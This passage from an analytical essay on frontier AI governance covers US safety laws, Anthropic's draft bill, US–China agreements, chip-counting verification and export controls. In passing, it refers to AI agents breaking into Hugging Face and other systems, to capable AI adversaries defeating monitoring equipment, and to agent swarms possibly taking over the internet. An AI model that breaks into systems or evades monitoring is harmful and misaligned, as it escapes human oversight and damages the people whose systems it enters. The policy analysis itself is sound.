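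Any such limit also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. A regulator could impose a single method, but the score would not directly measure how well a model can break into computers.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection. They think scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous work official approval. The law could require developers to prove that a model is safe, but nobody knows what would count as proof for a system much more capable than its testers. A ban avoids that problem but gives up the benefits of the banned systems. The Sanders–Casar bill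 would permanently ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Companies might also meet the requirements only on paper. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help, provided they could publish their findings.

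Critics have better grounds for doubting whether Anthropic will fight for these principles. The draft bill it circulated in October would have let the Commerce Department block a model only by meeting a high threshold and persuading a federal judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that no other federal agency could have stopped a model on its own, and that federal rules would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

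Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and he promised to revise its treatment of state laws, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said one possible reason for limiting officials' power is that a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency shutdown. Anthropic had cause to worry about this. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

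Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he predicted that Anthropic would vigorously oppose strong laws, regardless of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote. As a fair test, he proposed that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

### What the laws have changed

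The four laws have so far most clearly affected what companies publish. For example, OpenAI published a summary of Astra's training data in the EU's format. The leading developers' safety policies are weaker evidence of the laws' effect, because most of those policies existed before any of the laws applied.

Mowshowitz also claims that Anthropic wrote one framework for California and kept another for itself. Anthropic did publish a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Having both is not necessarily dishonest, since a voluntary policy can promise more than the law requires. But California can fine a company for breaking its legal framework, which gives the company a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy. Two months later, SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise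 to pause. A developer can even weaken its legal framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. The public also can't easily judge whether incident reporting works, because California publishes only anonymised summaries. When Google revealed Gemini's break-ins, outsiders could not tell whether it had already reported them to the state or was required to.

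Officials have changed companies' conduct more visibly with older laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to training on their data. The US government's export controls on Anthropic's models are another example. In both cases an official could stop a product immediately, and the three state laws do not rely on that power.

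Nobody seems to have published a study comparing developers covered by these laws with developers that are not. Such a study would be difficult because the laws cover all the leading American developers, and the accidents of summer 2026 changed safety practices at the same time. Researchers could still compare companies just above and below California's $500 million threshold, or compare how long each developer tested its models before and after January 2026.

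Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers better evidence that a statute can redirect a digital industry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In its model of the market, the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

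The GDPR clearly changed what developers offered, but it also drove many apps off the market. Counting apps doesn't show whether the remaining ones treated people's data better. The law applied even to small app makers, for whom compliance can cost more than an app earns. The American frontier laws put most of their duties on companies with large revenues, so they are much less likely to drive developers out of the market.

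## Agreements between states

A strict American law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, and no higher authority could punish either government for racing. Even so, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly each side would notice the other cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, *d* is the chance of another round. If a player can cheat unnoticed for *n* rounds before its rival retaliates, staying careful is at least as good as cheating when

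*dⁿ* ≥ 1/3

*d* has to be at least 0.33 if detection takes one round, 0.83 if it takes six, and 0.91 if it takes twelve. Whether restraint is rational for two governments can therefore depend on whether they can check on each other. Restraint would also break down if either government expected a short lead to become permanent, because the later rounds would no longer matter.

### What the two governments have said

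President Trump has rejected international limits on AI outright. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. He also said the technology has "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

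President Xi Jinping talks more about cooperation, but his public proposals have mostly been about access to AI rather than the pace of its development. In a speech in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to adopt open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals would help poorer countries and spread Chinese technology. They are hard to reconcile with any future agreement to restrict a dangerous model, because published weights cannot be withdrawn.

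In September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue", although the White House had said that the leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News. Neither version of the sentence announcing the channel defines "incident", which matters more than the difference in names.

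The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it doesn't restrain anyone. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, American officials could explain within hours that no one had ordered it. This would work only if Chinese officials believed them and the American developer admitted the problem promptly, which Google did not do with Gemini's break-ins.

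US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Trump said they had not discussed a definition of superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

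The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". In November 2024 the two governments had already agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

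Both countries benefit from these promises, because neither wants faulty software to start a war. But the promises are almost impossible to check. An outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

None of the reported results limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump and Xi have not resolved their disputes over AI chips, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks they may prefer to build trust first on something easier, such as farm trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

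### Four levels of agreement

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible global agreements from most to least feasible, according to DT Next's summary. The table adds rough judgments, which are not his, about what a state would gain by cheating and how the other side might find out.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | How the other side might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Little from letting the public do it; possibly a secret weapon | Testing public models; defectors or spies for a state programme |
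| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | A few weeks or months of sales | Comparing the released model with the one that passed |
| Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | Months at first, then a growing lead | Inspecting how developers use models in their own research |
| Slow AI development as a whole | Possibly a decisive lead | Counting chips and checking what they are doing |

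Even the first level has sceptics. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". The Soviet Union's secret programme supports his view in cases where governments themselves want biological weapons. The agreement looks more useful against terrorists, who threaten both countries. Either government could ask the other's public models the same dangerous questions and compare the answers. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights might have to rely on filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

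Joint testing would go further than the exchange of good practices that Bessent described, because each side would have to accept test results that the other could see. But it would miss any model that a company or army uses only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

For the third level, Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Each country kept enough missiles to deter the other, and the world was less exposed to destruction. He argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast similarly gives up little strategic advantage.

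In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the medians of very wide ranges. A country that secretly skipped the wait would gain roughly that much time, if nothing else differed. If the American lead is six to twelve months, a five-month gain could use up most of it or less than half.

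The missile comparison fails in one respect, because an advantage in self-improvement compounds, while a country that hides ten missiles has ten extra missiles however long it waits. Suppose two countries agree to double their models' capability once a year, and one secretly doubles it every six months. After a year the cheating country is ahead by a factor of two, and after three years by a factor of eight. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a breach of the agreed rate much sooner than they would have to find a few hidden missiles.

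The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks a general slowdown is unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, calls the necessary coordination between countries highly unrealistic in the current state of the world. They may well be right about the politics, but a general slowdown that capped computing power could be easier to verify than a speed limit on self-improvement. Inspectors can count chips, but to verify a waiting period they would have to know what researchers do with software inside their own offices.

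Lifland still thinks a general slowdown is necessary. He expects making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States could not do it alone. In his model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

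This plan's weakness is that an American pause gives China a reason to prolong the talks, since each month of negotiation would narrow the American lead. A short deadline would reduce that incentive. A pause would also be a far more convincing signal than a speech, because a government that was not serious about an agreement would be unlikely to accept a smaller lead.

### What inspectors could count

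Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much computation. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips or eight years on 1,000. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts continuously, more than 100,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power becomes heat.

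Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would use these traces. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications they already have. Monitoring of this kind would work roughly as follows:

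1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors compare the declaration with factory and sales records.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, and confirm that any chips the treaty has idled are powered off.
3. Engineers limit the bandwidth between groups of working chips.
4. Analysts look for unexplained power use and heat that could reveal an undeclared site.

The bandwidth limit would slow connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs but leave most customers' use of existing models unaffected. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, but a much smaller group can answer a customer's question.

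To verify an agreement on AI development, tracking chips matters more than searching for data centres, because a government could hide 100,000 chips by splitting them among ordinary factories with their own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rogue data centres would be difficult to find, and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

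The count of AI chips has to be very accurate. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for only 950,000, the missing 5% could complete the run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Chips that a country makes for itself are the hardest to track, because inspectors would need access to its factories as well as its data centres. China would be much easier to monitor if it bought most of its chips from Nvidia than if it had built its own supply.

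Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would have drawbacks, such as requiring the United States to give up its lead. Trump and Amodei both want to keep that lead, though they disagree about much else.

### What inspectors would miss

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations could do what once took 10²⁶. A hidden project would need an eighth as many chips, so the limit would have to keep falling and the chip count would have to keep getting more accurate. The draft treaty therefore restricts research too, but inspectors can't detect ideas by their heat, as they might a data centre. They would have to rely on interviews, informers and the difficulty of keeping hundreds of specialists quiet, though the Soviet Union managed to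 keep the specialists in its biological weapons programme quiet for years.

A developer could also spread a training run over several smaller sites that exchange updates less often. This usually wastes some computing power, but a government trying to evade a treaty might accept that.

The distinction between training and running a model is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model while it attempts tasks, which can look like serving customers. A country that stopped all training could still set thousands of copies of an existing model to work on AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a partial remedy, in which both countries would require their models to follow a shared specification that forbids violating international agreements. Each side would then need evidence that the other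 had trained its models that way.

The same work warns that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries. An AI system that can find unknown flaws in a well-defended server might also find them in the monitoring equipment. This is a good reason to develop and install the equipment early, while people still understand the systems it has to monitor.

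### Whether export controls buy time

The United States is already trying to steer AI development in China by restricting Chinese access to chips. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy, and they need a licence to buy it. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

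*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, says the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, but does not explain the figures. If these figures are roughly right, five times as much computing power has produced a lead of only months in the models. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, which also suggests a lead of months.

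Anthropic reads this as evidence for stricter controls. It says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, that lack of computing power holds them back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes. Amodei wants the government to act against chip smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures. Its reading may be correct, but the same figures would appear if computing power mattered less than Anthropic thinks, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

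Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent said this was because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the export controls could remain effective for years, but they may also be pushing China to develop its own chips sooner, which would make the controls ineffective. China would then have a chip industry that foreign inspectors could not easily track.

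Part of the case for controls is that they could help states negotiate. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's aim to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would also make it easier for both sides to agree on limits later. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about the danger, an agreement that depends on several years of controls would come too late to address it.

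Critics think the controls make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, which makes the contest look zero-sum. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci grants that Amodei's arguments for controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public opposition to cooperating with it against a common threat. That research did not test political leaders, and Xi kept asking for cooperation after both the essay and the new chip rules.

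In Armstrong's model, both sides of this dispute could be partly right. The leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also double the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than the enmity. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can settle the matter with the available evidence, because the lead can be measured at least roughly but the enmity cannot.

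### Sharing AI in return for restraint

The leading country could also offer its rival some of the technology in exchange for holding back. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

A simple model shows when both sides would accept. Suppose a safe future with advanced AI is worth 1, and whoever wins a race takes all of it. The leader wins with probability *q*. Racing ends in a disaster, worth nothing to either side, with probability *r*, and an agreement reduces that probability to *r*′. If the agreement promises the follower a share *s* of the benefits, both sides prefer it to racing when

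(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*′) < *s* < 1 − *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*′)

With *q* = 0.8, *r* = 0.3 and *r*′ = 0.05, racing is worth 0.56 to the leader and 0.14 to the follower, while the agreement leaves 0.95 to divide. Both do better under the agreement if the follower's share is between 15% and 41%. This range exists only because the agreement reduces the risk. If both governments thought that racing was no more dangerous than the agreement, no division would leave both better off. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than a more generous offer would.

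The follower also has to worry that once it has held back, the leader may be so far ahead that it can stop sharing without fear. The leader has to worry that shared technology will help the follower if the agreement collapses. Suppose sharing cuts the leader's chance of winning a later race from 80% to 60%, which lowers the value of that race to the leader from 0.56 to 0.42. If the leader has promised a 20% share, the agreement is worth 0.76 to the leader while it lasts. The leader should then accept if it thinks the chance of collapse is below 59%. That threshold is fairly tolerant, but it depends on the leader believing that the race is as dangerous as the model assumes.

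How well each side is protected depends heavily on what the leader shares. Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw than published weights, so it protects the leader more and the follower less. Chips fall in between, because the follower keeps the ones it has but needs new ones every few years. The small number of orders for H200s suggests that Beijing would not give up much for second-tier chips, though it might for better ones or for early access to medical discoveries. Delivering the benefits in stages, each after a successful inspection, would limit what either side could lose if the other broke its word.
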